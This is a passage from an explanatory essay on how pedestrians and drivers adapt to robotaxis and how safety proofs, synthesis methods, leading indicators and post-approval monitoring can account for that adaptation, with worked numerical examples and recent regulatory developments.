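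Later reports should be read with the same care. The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarized in June 2026 drew on records of hundreds of incidents, including some in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones or flooded streets. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. By then, California had adopted rules that let police cite the companies operating driverless cars.

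Regulators went further in November, when NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether a December 2025 software recall stopped the vehicles from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed the recall.

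On November 17, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It had suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places that May while it reviewed how its cars handle such zones.

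None of this reporting links the incidents to the more assertive driving style. A cautious car can also pass a school bus or enter a work zone if its software misreads the scene, and a growing fleet will have more incidents of every kind. To test for a link, someone would have to compare how often per mile the cars made the same mistake on similar roads before and after the change.

### People who learned the old car

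In the cases so far, people learned how the car behaves while the car stayed the same. When a company changes that behavior, people still expect what the old version did. The driver in Austin who goes out of turn, for example, expects Waymo cars to wait for her. If a software update changes that, nobody tells her, and the car looks the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of drivers have learned to go first when a robotaxi has priority at a four-way stop, and that the robotaxi goes anyway 2 percent of the time. Both then set off together in 0.6 percent of encounters. If an update makes the robotaxi go anyway 40 percent of the time, that rises to 12 percent, 20 times the earlier rate, until drivers notice. If only 5 percent of drivers then still go out of turn, it falls to 2 percent. Somebody will brake in most of these conflicts, and avoiding a collision depends on it.

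False expectations are more dangerous when an update makes a car more assertive than when it makes the car more cautious. After a more assertive update, some people who remember the old behavior will step or pull out when they should wait, while after a more cautious one they will wait when they don't need to. A company could therefore make its cars more cautious overnight with little risk of this kind, but has good reason to make them more assertive slowly and publicly. Ludwick said that Waymo updates its software regularly, which might mean many small changes. Small changes make each surprise milder, but they are harder for people outside the company to notice and learn from.

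Updating a car's driving policy from π₁ to π₂ also affects the evidence behind a proof. At first, people still do the things in B(π₁), which they learned around the old policy, and they move to B(π₂) later. Recordings from before the update therefore describe people's behavior in the first weeks fairly well but may be wrong about the following year, while recordings from a year later may be wrong about the first weeks. A safety argument for π₂ has to hold in both periods and in the months between them, when only some people have adapted.

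If people do learn, the more assertive style may well achieve what Sequential Chicken is meant to, without any programmed collisions. Drivers who expect the robotaxi to take its turn have less reason to go out of turn. Waymo hasn't published figures showing whether other road users now give way to its cars more often.

### Unmarked cars

A company might make the car harder to recognize instead of changing how it behaves. If people can't tell which cars are automated, they have to treat each one as though a fallible human might be driving. In the Dutch simulator experiment, drivers left less room in front of defensive automated cars only when they could recognize them.

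Robotaxis are hard to disguise because people recognize their large sensors and can often see that the driver's seat is empty. Disguising them also becomes less useful as automated cars become more common, because any given car is then more likely to stop. And if people can't tell which cars are automated, they can't learn how those cars behave, including that a newly assertive one will take its turn.

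Evidence on whether a vehicle's appearance affects pedestrians is mixed. Camara and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggesting that pedestrians may cross differently depending on how an automated vehicle looks, but the same researchers' 2019 experiment found no such effect.

### External displays

Displays on the outside of a car can show people what it is about to do. In the studies that Camara and colleagues review, displays changed how pedestrians crossed. In one study, a car had artificial eyes that showed pedestrians it had detected them, which helped them decide faster and feel safer. Other studies found that a car's movement matters more than eye contact or similar cues.

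A display can prevent misunderstandings, such as Schreiber's surprise when the car pulled away behind him, but it is much less likely to prevent exploitation. A sign reading "not stopping" won't deter anyone who knows the car will stop anyway. Eyes on the car that confirm it has detected someone could make matters worse, because they remove one of the few remaining reasons to doubt that it will brake.

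### Penalties for getting in the way

Fines make going first costly without putting anyone in danger, and in theory they don't have to be frequent. If people value their time at $20 an hour, saving 5 seconds is worth about 3 cents. A $50 fine would outweigh that if the police caught more than 1 in 1,800 offenders. Robotaxis record their surroundings, so there would be plenty of evidence.

British law already covers the worst cases by making it an offence to obstruct free passage along a highway or to interfere with vehicles in an obviously dangerous way. Some respondents to the Law Commissions wanted a specific offence of impeding an automated vehicle, and one suggested using the vehicle's sensor data to prosecute. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any new law against crossing the road wherever people choose. A group of local officials pointed out that many rural roads have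 no sidewalk, so a ban could cut off public footpaths.

The authorities would also have to identify pedestrians to fine them. Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to identify jaywalkers. They expect data-protection law to be an obstacle to such systems in Europe. They also list milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or showing offenders on a screen, but it is unclear whether a company may legally impose even these on the public.

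Penalties can apply only to people who break a rule. A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis stop, and now steps onto a marked crosswalk when one is closer than the proof assumes, may not be breaking any law.

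## Can human adaptation be built into the verified model?

If a company can't stop people from changing how they behave around its cars, its engineers can try to prove a safety property that still holds when they do. The most cautious approach would be to assume nothing about people except their physical limits.

Suppose a car is driving at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) toward a crosswalk where pedestrians have a red light, and a woman is standing 1 m from the car's path. At a brisk walk of 2 m/s, she could reach that path in half a second, about as long as it takes to begin braking.

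*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) states that safety is usually impossible to guarantee if road users may follow any path. A proof about this car therefore has to either assume something about the woman's behavior or guarantee something weaker than the absence of collisions.

### Guaranteeing less

A robot has passive safety if it never touches anyone while it is moving, though people may still walk into it once it has stopped. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this property for a broad class of robots. The proof assumes only that nobody moves faster than some speed V, so people may go in any direction and change course at any time.

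In the basic version, the robot may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest person is more than

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V))

and otherwise it must brake or stay stopped. Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking, A its greatest acceleration, and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far a person could approach while it stops. The rest covers the movement of both before the next decision, and the extra braking the robot needs if it has sped up. The proof shows that a moving robot always keeps at least the first two terms in hand.

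With the values from the earlier RSS example (b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s², ε = 0.5 s), a car at 50 km/h needs 31 m if people move at up to 2 m/s. It needs 39 m for the jaywalker at 4.6 m/s in the IEEE overview, and 62 m for the runner at 12.4 m/s. The maximum speed assumed for people, V, is a symbol in the theorem, so engineers who find that people have started running across can raise its value without redoing the proof.

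But under this rule the car hardly moves when people are close. The rule ignores where people are heading, so the woman counts as a danger even if she is walking away. A car that always had somebody within 5 m could not choose to accelerate once it reached about 10 km/h, and with somebody within 1.7 m it could not set off at all. The proof would remain correct even if people learned this and held the car in place by standing beside it.

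Passive safety also allows a robot to stop where somebody can't avoid hitting it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop too. That room is V²/2c + τV, where V is their speed, c is the least braking they can manage and τ is their longest reaction time. For a cyclist at 5 m/s who brakes at 3 m/s² and reacts within a second, it comes to 9.2 m. If cyclists learn that robots keep out of their way and start looking up less often, τ might rise to 2 seconds, and the room needed to 14.2 m. The stronger guarantee is better for the cyclist, but it also depends on how hard people brake and how fast they react, and complacency could easily slow their reactions.

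### Assuming that people obey the law

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define legal safety as never causing an accident while other people do anything the traffic rules allow. Under this definition, a car may assume that people will wait for a green light, so it can keep moving. They call the method online verification because their software checks for legal safety while the car is driving.

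The car's ordinary planning software proposes a path. The safety layer works out everywhere other road users could lawfully reach in the next few seconds and looks for a fallback maneuver, such as braking to a stop, that avoids all those places. If it finds one, the car may follow the start of the proposed path. If it doesn't, the car carries out the fallback that the safety layer checked in the previous round.

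The software starts with the limits on pedestrians in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues. It assumes that pedestrians walk at no more than 2 m/s, accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², and cross only where they have priority. If they carelessly step onto the road elsewhere, it assumes that they stop as soon as they can or, if they cross anyway, take the shortest way across. When a pedestrian's movements contradict one of these rules, the software drops that rule for that pedestrian. It raises the speed and acceleration limits if it measures higher values.

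Koschi and colleagues simulate nearly the situation above, with a woman walking toward a red light at 1.35 m/s while a car approaches at 13.8 m/s. She would need 1.5 m to stop if she slowed down at 0.6 m/s². Once she is closer to the curb than that, the software predicts that she will be on the road, although she hasn't broken any rule yet, and the car plans to swerve into the next lane. Half a second later she is on the crossing, and swerving is still the only way to miss her. If the car had been traveling at 12.5 m/s, it could have braked in time.

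So if another vehicle occupies the next lane, her survival may depend on how fast the car was going before she broke the rule. The fallback maneuver was planned to avoid the places she could lawfully be, and she is now outside them. Once the software drops the rule, it correctly accounts for where she could go, but a safe maneuver may no longer exist. Pek says the car then tries to make the collision less severe, and that its makers could show that somebody else broke the rules. As with RSS, the guarantee is about who causes a crash.

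The published tests provide little evidence about people who have adapted. Koschi and colleagues checked the movement limits against recordings of 11 pedestrians filmed from a moving vehicle and 389 filmed in Zurich, and every recorded position fell inside the predicted area. But the acceleration limit came from the Zurich recordings, so checking it against them is a weaker test than checking it against new data. Someone who goes from a standstill to 1.4 m/s within a second of stepping off the curb has accelerated at more than twice the limit.

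Pek ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW, using foam dummies for a car and a pedestrian, and the safety layer avoided collisions even when the planning software proposed random maneuvers. He also replayed real traffic from the Munich area in which a man looking at his phone suddenly crosses the road. The simulated car slowed down and let him pass. But Pek had removed the no-crossing rule for this man while he was still on the sidewalk, and suggests that separate prediction software could decide when to do this. The test shows that the safety layer works when the crossing is predicted in advance. Adaptation makes that prediction harder, and the proof doesn't cover it.

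The method also rewards people for breaking the rules. While the woman stands on the curb, the car may drive past on the assumption that she will stay there. If she puts a foot on the road, it has to allow for her crossing. CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, likewise drops an assumption only for the person who breaks it, which leaves the car less room to drive in. Anyone who wants to go first therefore has a reason to learn to step out. Engineers could drop the no-crossing rule for everybody near a curb, but that would bring back most of the original problem.

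### Controllers that fail gradually

Another approach is to specify how the car should behave when its assumptions are false, as they sometimes will be. This research comes from reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller from an assumption A and a guarantee G. The controller is correct by construction, so nobody has to verify it afterwards.

It is correct only in the sense that "if A, then G" holds. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, explain why this isn't enough. Suppose A is "nobody ever enters the crosswalk on red". Once the woman enters on red, A is false for good, and the conditional is true whatever the controller does next. The controller could ignore every later pedestrian, including those who wait for the green light. Synthesis tools can use this freedom, for example to produce a smaller circuit.

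A controller can also satisfy the conditional by making A false itself. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win as long as none of the players gets injured, and then injures one. Similarly, if a traffic signal never turned green for pedestrians, someone would eventually cross on red, and the signal would no longer be required to give everyone a turn. This is a simple model of behavioral adaptation in which the machine's own policy causes the behavior that breaks the assumption.

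They want controllers to be correct, to keep satisfying the guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, to keep trying when success depends on other people's cooperation, and to help the environment meet the assumptions. None of the methods they review achieves all four goals. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) addresses the need to keep trying with controllers that satisfy the guarantees for at least some behavior of the environment whenever that is possible.

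The guarantees for robust controllers are often too weak for traffic. The tool in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) builds controllers in which a finite number of violated assumptions leads to only a finite number of violated guarantees. This is acceptable for a computer chip that can drop a request and carry on, but not for a car that is guaranteed never to hit anybody, because even one violation means it has hit someone.

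A controller is k-resilient if it satisfies all its guarantees despite up to k violations of its assumptions in a row, as long as it then gets enough time without violations to recover. Suppose a car can cope with one pedestrian who steps out on red, and then needs 8 seconds to restore its safe distances. If this happens every few minutes at launch, the guarantee holds. If people learn that the car stops for them, and someone starts stepping out every 5 seconds, the car never has time to recover and the guarantee no longer holds, even though each pedestrian is doing the same thing as before.

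Engineers can also revise the assumptions after a violation. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, automate this by searching for weaker assumptions that fit what happened, while weakening the guarantees as little as possible. In one example, a component gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. Its specification assumed that nobody would ever lock the connection, but somebody did. An earlier method dropped both this assumption and the guarantee that no device gets access during a lock. A better repair is to assume that the connection always becomes available again eventually, which keeps all the guarantees. In their five case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

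The corresponding repair on the street would replace "nobody blocks the lane" with "anybody who blocks the lane eventually leaves it". The car could then still guarantee that it eventually gets through. But this assumption is much harder to check because, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* points out, nobody can ever observe a violation of an "eventually" assumption, since the event may still happen later. A repair is also based on how people behaved around the old controller, and they may respond differently to the new one.

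Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions more because they make synthesis succeed than because they describe the real environment. An automatic search for repairs could make this worse, because it selects assumptions that are consistent with the violations seen so far and still allow a controller to be synthesized, but those assumptions may not hold next year.

### Modeling how people respond

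None of these methods predicts how the woman's choice depends on the car's policy. The safety argument holds only if B(π), the things people do once they are used to the driving policy π, lies inside the assumption A. A good model of her choices would let engineers work out B(π) before anyone encountered the car.

Game theory offers models of human adaptation. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who reaches a crosswalk as a car approaches and can wait, walk or ride across. The cyclist can tell whether the car is automated. Stopping is always an automated car's best choice, so the cyclist rides. As the share of automated cars rises in the simulations, cyclists become bolder, but collisions still become rarer.

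They then add a fine of 15 points for crossing in front of a car that stops, and in the new game the cyclist waits while the car goes. But they also raise the value of waiting when the car also stops, from 3 points to 15. With the fine alone, riding in front of a stopping car would be worth 5 points and waiting only 3, so the outcome would not change. The model's forecast of how people respond to a new rule therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

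The cyclist in this game also reasons perfectly. Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, use a formula that allows for mistakes, called quantal response. If D is how much better crossing is for the woman than waiting, she crosses with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

where λ measures how consistently she picks the better option. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she approaches perfect rationality. The table uses invented values of D for a woman who expects the car to keep going and for the same woman once she has learned that it yields.

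| λ | Expects the car to keep going (D = −3) | Expects the car to yield (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 73% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.8% |

Here the model can represent adaptation as a change in D, without any change in the woman's character. But because the formula never gives a probability of exactly zero, a proof can use it only to put an upper limit on how often she steps out, not to rule it out.

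In Dang and colleagues' framework, the car estimates during each encounter how rational the pedestrian is and how many steps ahead she reasons. These estimates should help with individual differences, but they could mislead the car about adaptation. Suppose the software assumes that D is −3, but half of all pedestrians cross. If it can adjust only λ, its estimate will imply that they choose at random. It would then predict that driving more assertively makes no difference, because people who choose at random don't respond to anything. But if they are crossing because they have learned that the car yields, they would respond strongly.

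Planning software can use a response model directly. The software in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making* (Varga, Brand and colleagues, 2025) predicts a pedestrian's speed from how long before the car she would reach their meeting point. The longer her lead, the faster she is predicted to walk. With a 3-second lead, a cautious pedestrian (c = 3 in the model) walks at half her normal speed and a bolder one (c = 1) at 88 percent. The software also accounts for how the car's braking will change her behavior.

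Varga and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 25 participants. Encounters were generally shorter than with a conservative planner that ignored interaction, but safety margins were also smaller. A much simpler set of rules that also accounted for the pedestrian's intentions did about as well. Because the planner trades off safety against comfort and speed, the experiment is evidence of smoother traffic but doesn't prove a limit on collisions.

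One could build a proof on a response model by showing that B(π) stays inside A for everyone who behaves as the model predicts. The environment assumption would then be the model itself, including its payoffs and its values of λ or c. This is an improvement if those quantities change more slowly than behavior does. They can still change, for instance if people discover that stopping the cars is fun, or fear a collision less because the cars seem safe.

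### Guarantees for a set of populations

Engineers could prove an upper limit on the crash rate that holds for every population in some set, instead of predicting one response. Statisticians call this distributional robustness. The engineers start with a measured distribution of pedestrian behavior, decide how far the real distribution might move from it, and calculate the worst crash rate within that range.

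The answer depends heavily on how the engineers measure the distance. In an invented example, the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and all the other encounters are harmless. If the engineers allow any 0.1 percent of encounters to change in any way, the worst case is that all of those become late crossings. The limit is then 101 crashes per 100,000 encounters, which is about a hundred times the measured rate and probably useless for a safety case.

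They could instead assume that no kind of behavior becomes more than r times as common as before. The crash rate then rises by at most a factor of r, so with r = 5 the limit is 5 per 100,000. In the two-car example, where close cut-ins tripled, r = 3 would have been just large enough to cover the change.

That is a much more useful guarantee, and it would cover much ordinary learning. But exploitation could break it, because people who look for the latest moment at which the car still brakes may turn a very rare act into a common one. An act that never appeared in the recordings has a measured rate of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by r. Engineers could use the sensitivity ε from performative prediction to decide how large to make the set, but they don't know ε before release.

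### The systems view

The work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer and influential safety researcher, gives reason to doubt that improving the model of the pedestrian is enough. He argued in the 1990s that people at every level of an organization look for ways to save effort and money. Each shortcut makes sense to the person who takes it, but together the shortcuts move the system closer to the limits of safe operation. On this view, systems normally adapt under pressure, and designers should expect it.

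Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of the whole system that controls a hazard, including managers and regulators as well as machines. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components interact in ways nobody controlled. Verifying components one by one therefore can't establish that the system is safe.

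The woman at the crosswalk is then only one of several people who adapt. She saves a few seconds by stepping out early, and the company makes the car more assertive so that its passengers arrive on time. Uber's test program fits Rasmussen's account fairly well, since Uber halved the crew of each vehicle and rarely checked on the remaining operator. A model of one car and one pedestrian leaves out these company decisions, however well it represents the pedestrian's choices.

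People who verify systems can accept most of this. Mitsch and colleagues write that verification can show the absence of bugs in a model but can't show whether the model is realistic. Supporters of verification would reply that a conditional proof still tells engineers which assumptions to watch and how much each matters. "People may adapt" is too vague to act on. The passive-safety theorem turns it into a question about V, and with the values used above, each additional 1 m/s in people's top speed requires about 3 m more distance at 50 km/h. An accident investigator who knows only that systems drift can't say where to put a camera or what reading should cause alarm.

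This reply seems right but incomplete. It is a good reason to prefer an explicit assumption to an unstated one, but the list includes only what the engineers put into the model. If a proof assumes that pedestrians obey the signal, engineers know to count red-light crossings. The proof gives them no reason to ask whether the company plans to shorten the car's safety distances next spring. Someone also has to check whether people behave as assumed, and Uber apparently never looked at its recordings of the Tempe operator.

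## How would a safety argument detect that people have changed?

A company has to keep measuring people's behavior after launch to find out whether they still behave as its proof assumes. An assumption monitor is one such measurement. The company should decide beforehand which results would worry it, because people can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result as a fluke once they have seen it.

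### From an assumption to an alarm

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 15 m/s with a required gap of 15.0 m. Engineers can set up a monitor for close cut-ins in four steps.

The first step is to write the assumption about people's behavior in a form that could turn out to be false. For example, "In this city, drivers cut in less than 15 m ahead of our cars at most twice per 1,000 km" is specific enough to check, while "Other drivers behave reasonably" is too vague.

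Then they choose a measurable sign that the assumption is failing. In this example, the car's sensors can measure each gap directly, but other signs, such as the falling number of escalated reminders in the Tesla trial, can mislead.

The threshold should come from the safety case. In the invented example used earlier, two close cut-ins per 1,000 km led to 0.54 deaths per billion hours, and society might accept one death per billion hours. The argument therefore fails at about 3.7 close cut-ins per 1,000 km. The engineers might set the alarm at 3, because it takes time to confirm a change and respond to it.

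Finally, they decide what to do when the rate crosses a threshold. At 3, the company might stop expanding in that city and check whether drivers also brake harder after cutting in. At 3.7, it might suspend service on the worst roads until the engineers have revised the argument. They should choose these responses carefully, because some, such as leaving more room, may lead to more cut-ins.

Some assumptions are strict limits, for example that no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². Software in the car, called a runtime monitor, can check the braking of every car ahead against this limit during the drive. A reading of 9 m/s² shows that the assumption was false on that occasion. The reading usually comes too late to help that car, but the company can pool readings from the whole fleet.

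If nobody breaks an assumed limit in n independent encounters, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For a million crossings, that is about three per million. Engineers can get an earlier warning by tracking how close people come to the limit. Suppose the proof assumes that pedestrians never step out less than 20 m ahead of a vehicle, and the closest 1 percent used to step out within 30 m. If that distance shrinks to 24 m, the engineers have a reason to act before anyone has broken the assumption.

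### Leveson's leading indicators

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes a general method for choosing what to measure. Companies have long looked for leading indicators (signs that an accident is becoming more likely) and have often used general ones such as maintenance backlogs. Leveson thinks decades of this work have achieved little. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none helped predict the loss.

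Leveson starts from the assumptions that engineers made when they judged the system safe. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of these assumptions is broken or dangerously weak. Every indicator must trace back to at least one assumption, so that when the indicator changes, a company knows which part of its safety argument is in doubt. She adapted the idea from assumption-based planning, which the research organization RAND developed mainly for the US Army.

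She decides which assumptions to monitor by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating the probability. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing's 787 had two battery failures in its first 52,000 flight hours, although the assumed rate was one in 10 million. By her test, the assumption that pedestrians will keep waiting for robotaxis should be monitored even if nobody can say how likely it is to fail.

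Her method also includes plans for what to do about each assumption:

- Shaping actions help to keep it true. A fence beside a busy road, for instance, keeps pedestrians from stepping out.
- Hedging actions prepare for its failure, for example by having a slower driving mode tested and ready.
- Signposts are foreseeable events that trigger a review, such as doubling the fleet or releasing a more assertive driving policy.
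- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned or expected.

Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) present a four-step version of the method for aviation. The paper gives good reasons for the method but doesn't test whether companies that use it have fewer accidents. Most of its examples are accidents, where warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight.

### Indicators tied to a safety case

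UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, applies a similar idea through safety performance indicators (SPIs). In *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, Koopman (2021) explains that SPIs monitor whether the claims in a safety case are still valid. One such claim might be that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, which rests on narrower claims that it detects them, steers around them, and stops if it can't.

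Each claim can have its own indicator. For the claim about detection, it could be how often the sensors miss pedestrians. Koopman also suggests measuring how often the vehicle enters a buffer zone around pedestrians, and how long it spends closer to other traffic than the following-distance formula allows. If an indicator goes outside the range a claim allows, that claim and any that depend on it lose support, even if nobody has been hurt.

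Buffer-zone violations can increase because the car passes closer to people or because people step closer to the car. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, proposes recording how often someone enters the space in which a collision may be unavoidable, who did so, by how much, and how quickly the safe distance returned. Detecting adaptation requires knowing who entered the space. A company that checks only its own car's conduct could find no faults while pedestrians step out closer to the car every month.

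Perren and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how well such indicators predict crashes, and that this can only be done once the vehicles are in use. This matters less for monitoring an assumption than for forecasting crashes. If the safety case assumes two close cut-ins per 1,000 km and there are six, one of its premises is false, however well cut-ins predict crashes. But the company still needs to know how cut-ins relate to crashes before it can decide whether to suspend the service or just update its calculations.

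### How quickly a change becomes visible

Suppose that, for one company's cars, the share of cut-ins leaving less than 10 m rose over time from 51.8 to 68.0 percent, the difference between human-driven cars and the Waymo car in the Waymo recordings. The number of cut-ins needed in each of two periods to detect this is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is about 140 cut-ins in each period.

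A similar formula applies to events per kilometer. If the rate rises from r₁ to r₂, the distance needed in each period is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)². The table gives this distance for the worked case, in which close cut-ins tripled, and for a doubling of road deaths. The last row starts from the American rate for human drivers, which *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives as about one death per 74 million miles.

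| Change to detect | Distance needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Close cut-ins rise from 2 to 6 per 1,000 km | 4,000 km |
| Resulting crashes rise from 2 to 6 per billion km | 4 billion km |
| Deaths double from the American average | 2.8 billion km |

At its pace between March and June 2026, Waymo's fleet would cover 4,000 km in under ten minutes and 4 billion km in about 12 years. If the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, a doubling of deaths would take longer to detect than the table suggests.

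Even a single death rate is hard to establish. Perren and colleagues calculate that automated vehicles would have to drive about 612 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers on British urban roads. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would need almost 35 years to cover that distance. The software would change many times in those years, and Koopman and Widen say it is unclear how to combine miles driven with different versions.

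The figure of 140 cut-ins is optimistic because the formula treats each cut-in as independent and the two periods as otherwise alike. A sample of 140 cut-ins from one freeway ramp in a single rush hour would reveal little about a city. The share of close cut-ins can also rise simply because long ones have become rarer, so a company should count close cut-ins per kilometer as well.

Sensors on automated cars also record cut-ins on nearby human-driven cars, which can serve as a comparison group. If close cut-ins become more common on both, the cause is probably general, such as heavier traffic. If they increase only on the automated cars, drivers may have learned how those cars respond. But the automated cars may also have started leaving different gaps, so the company needs to record the gaps that drivers did not enter as well as those they did.

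### Slow drift

A large change is easy to detect if it happens between two measurements, but comparing each month with the one before can miss it if it happens gradually. Suppose the share of cut-ins under 10 m rises from 52 percent by half a point a month, and the company records 2,000 cut-ins a month. Each comparison would have about a 6 percent chance of flagging the change, barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms. After 32 months the share would have reached 68 percent, and the company would have had about two alarms, roughly as many as it would expect if nothing had changed.

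Comparing each month with the launch period works much better, and so does a method from factory quality control called a cumulative sum. Each month, the engineers subtract 52 percent from the share, subtract another 1 point to allow for noise, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Without noise, the total in this example reaches 5 points in the sixth month, when the share is 55 percent. An alarm set at 5 points would sound then, more than two years before the share reached 68 percent.

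Both methods fail if somebody keeps changing the baseline. Leveson describes how this happened at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before the 1984 gas leak. The plant had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a dangerous chemical cool, most likely to save money, and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake with better intentions by refitting its assumptions to the latest data after every software release and comparing people's behavior only with the new values.

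Leveson also notes that people find gradual shifts in social attitudes harder to imagine than sudden events, and so consider them less likely. A company that relies on its staff to notice that something feels different may not detect a gradual shift for a long time.

### Changes caused by the company's own updates

A software update to a company's cars can change the measurements before people change their behavior. Suppose 52 percent of cut-ins leave less than 10 m in the week before an update, 58 percent in the week after, and 68 percent six months later with the same software. Few drivers have had time to learn anything in the first week, so the 6-point rise probably comes from the car, which may now leave different gaps. Learning is a more likely explanation for the later 10-point rise, provided cut-ins on human-driven cars haven't changed in the same way.

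This works only if the software stays the same long enough. Perren and colleagues expect companies to update too often to measure safety by counting the collisions between updates. Cut-ins are common enough to count between updates, but people may need months to adapt. A company that updates every few weeks could keep the old driving policy in a few districts for comparison, unless the update fixes a danger.

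### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A monitor covers only the assumptions on the list. Leveson would include some about managers, such as the assumption that someone reviews the recordings of safety drivers, but engineers can't list assumptions they haven't thought of. For example, a resident interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had cycled in front of the car and slowed down for fun until it stopped. Few engineers would have listed the assumption that cyclists won't do this.

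Companies can look for surprises without naming them in advance, for example by reviewing every hard stop that fits no known category. Perren and colleagues recommend also using police reports, public reports and incident investigations, because a vehicle can't detect every relevant event itself. Companies could also interview residents regularly at little expense, since people who exploit the cars sometimes explain openly how they do it.

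### Data that only the operator has

The vehicles themselves collect the best measurements of how people treat robotaxis, so the company that depends on the safety argument also holds the evidence against it. Leveson warns that people may rationalize or ignore warnings that conflict with their other goals, which psychologists call defensive avoidance. For example, a manager who has promised to launch in three new cities has a reason to doubt an indicator that would delay the launches.

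In the system Perren and colleagues propose, operators collect the data, manufacturers calculate the indicators, and a regulator compares the indicators with human driving and with the vehicles' past performance. The regulator can independently judge what the indicators mean, but not how they were produced.

Outsiders could also test the cars themselves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests that need no access to a car's software. In one, the car drives in simulated traffic where dangerous encounters are more common than in real traffic, and the testers correct for this when they estimate the crash rate.

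The simulated road users are based on recordings of ordinary driving. If most of the people recorded had never encountered an automated car, the test would have the same weakness as a proof based on old recordings. The testers could correct this with newer data on people who have grown used to the cars, but they would probably have to get that data from the operators.

### What the rules require after approval

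The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, for countries with other approval systems. An official told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and safety management than on pass-or-fail vehicle tests. They also require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis.

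The draft required manufacturers to include other road users in the description of the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), which records the final drafting sessions, also mentions an annex that lists specific behaviors of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. But a list of behaviors doesn't oblige manufacturers to check whether those behaviors are becoming more common. In *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), Gardner's summary of what manufacturers must report includes safety-related incidents and system failures but doesn't mention changes in how other people behave.

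Under these rules, a manufacturer would have good reason to monitor such an assumption if it is written into the safety case, but might never have to if it is left out. The working group may still address this, because according to GlobalAutoRegs it has asked for permission to draft amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. There is also a proposal to add standards on safety performance indicators to the accompanying guidance.

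In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for regulating vehicles in use as well as approving them. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the government still had to develop the secondary legislation, including the rules on in-use monitoring. Perren and colleagues' proposal to record who comes too close to a vehicle would supply much of the necessary evidence, but it is only advice to the government.

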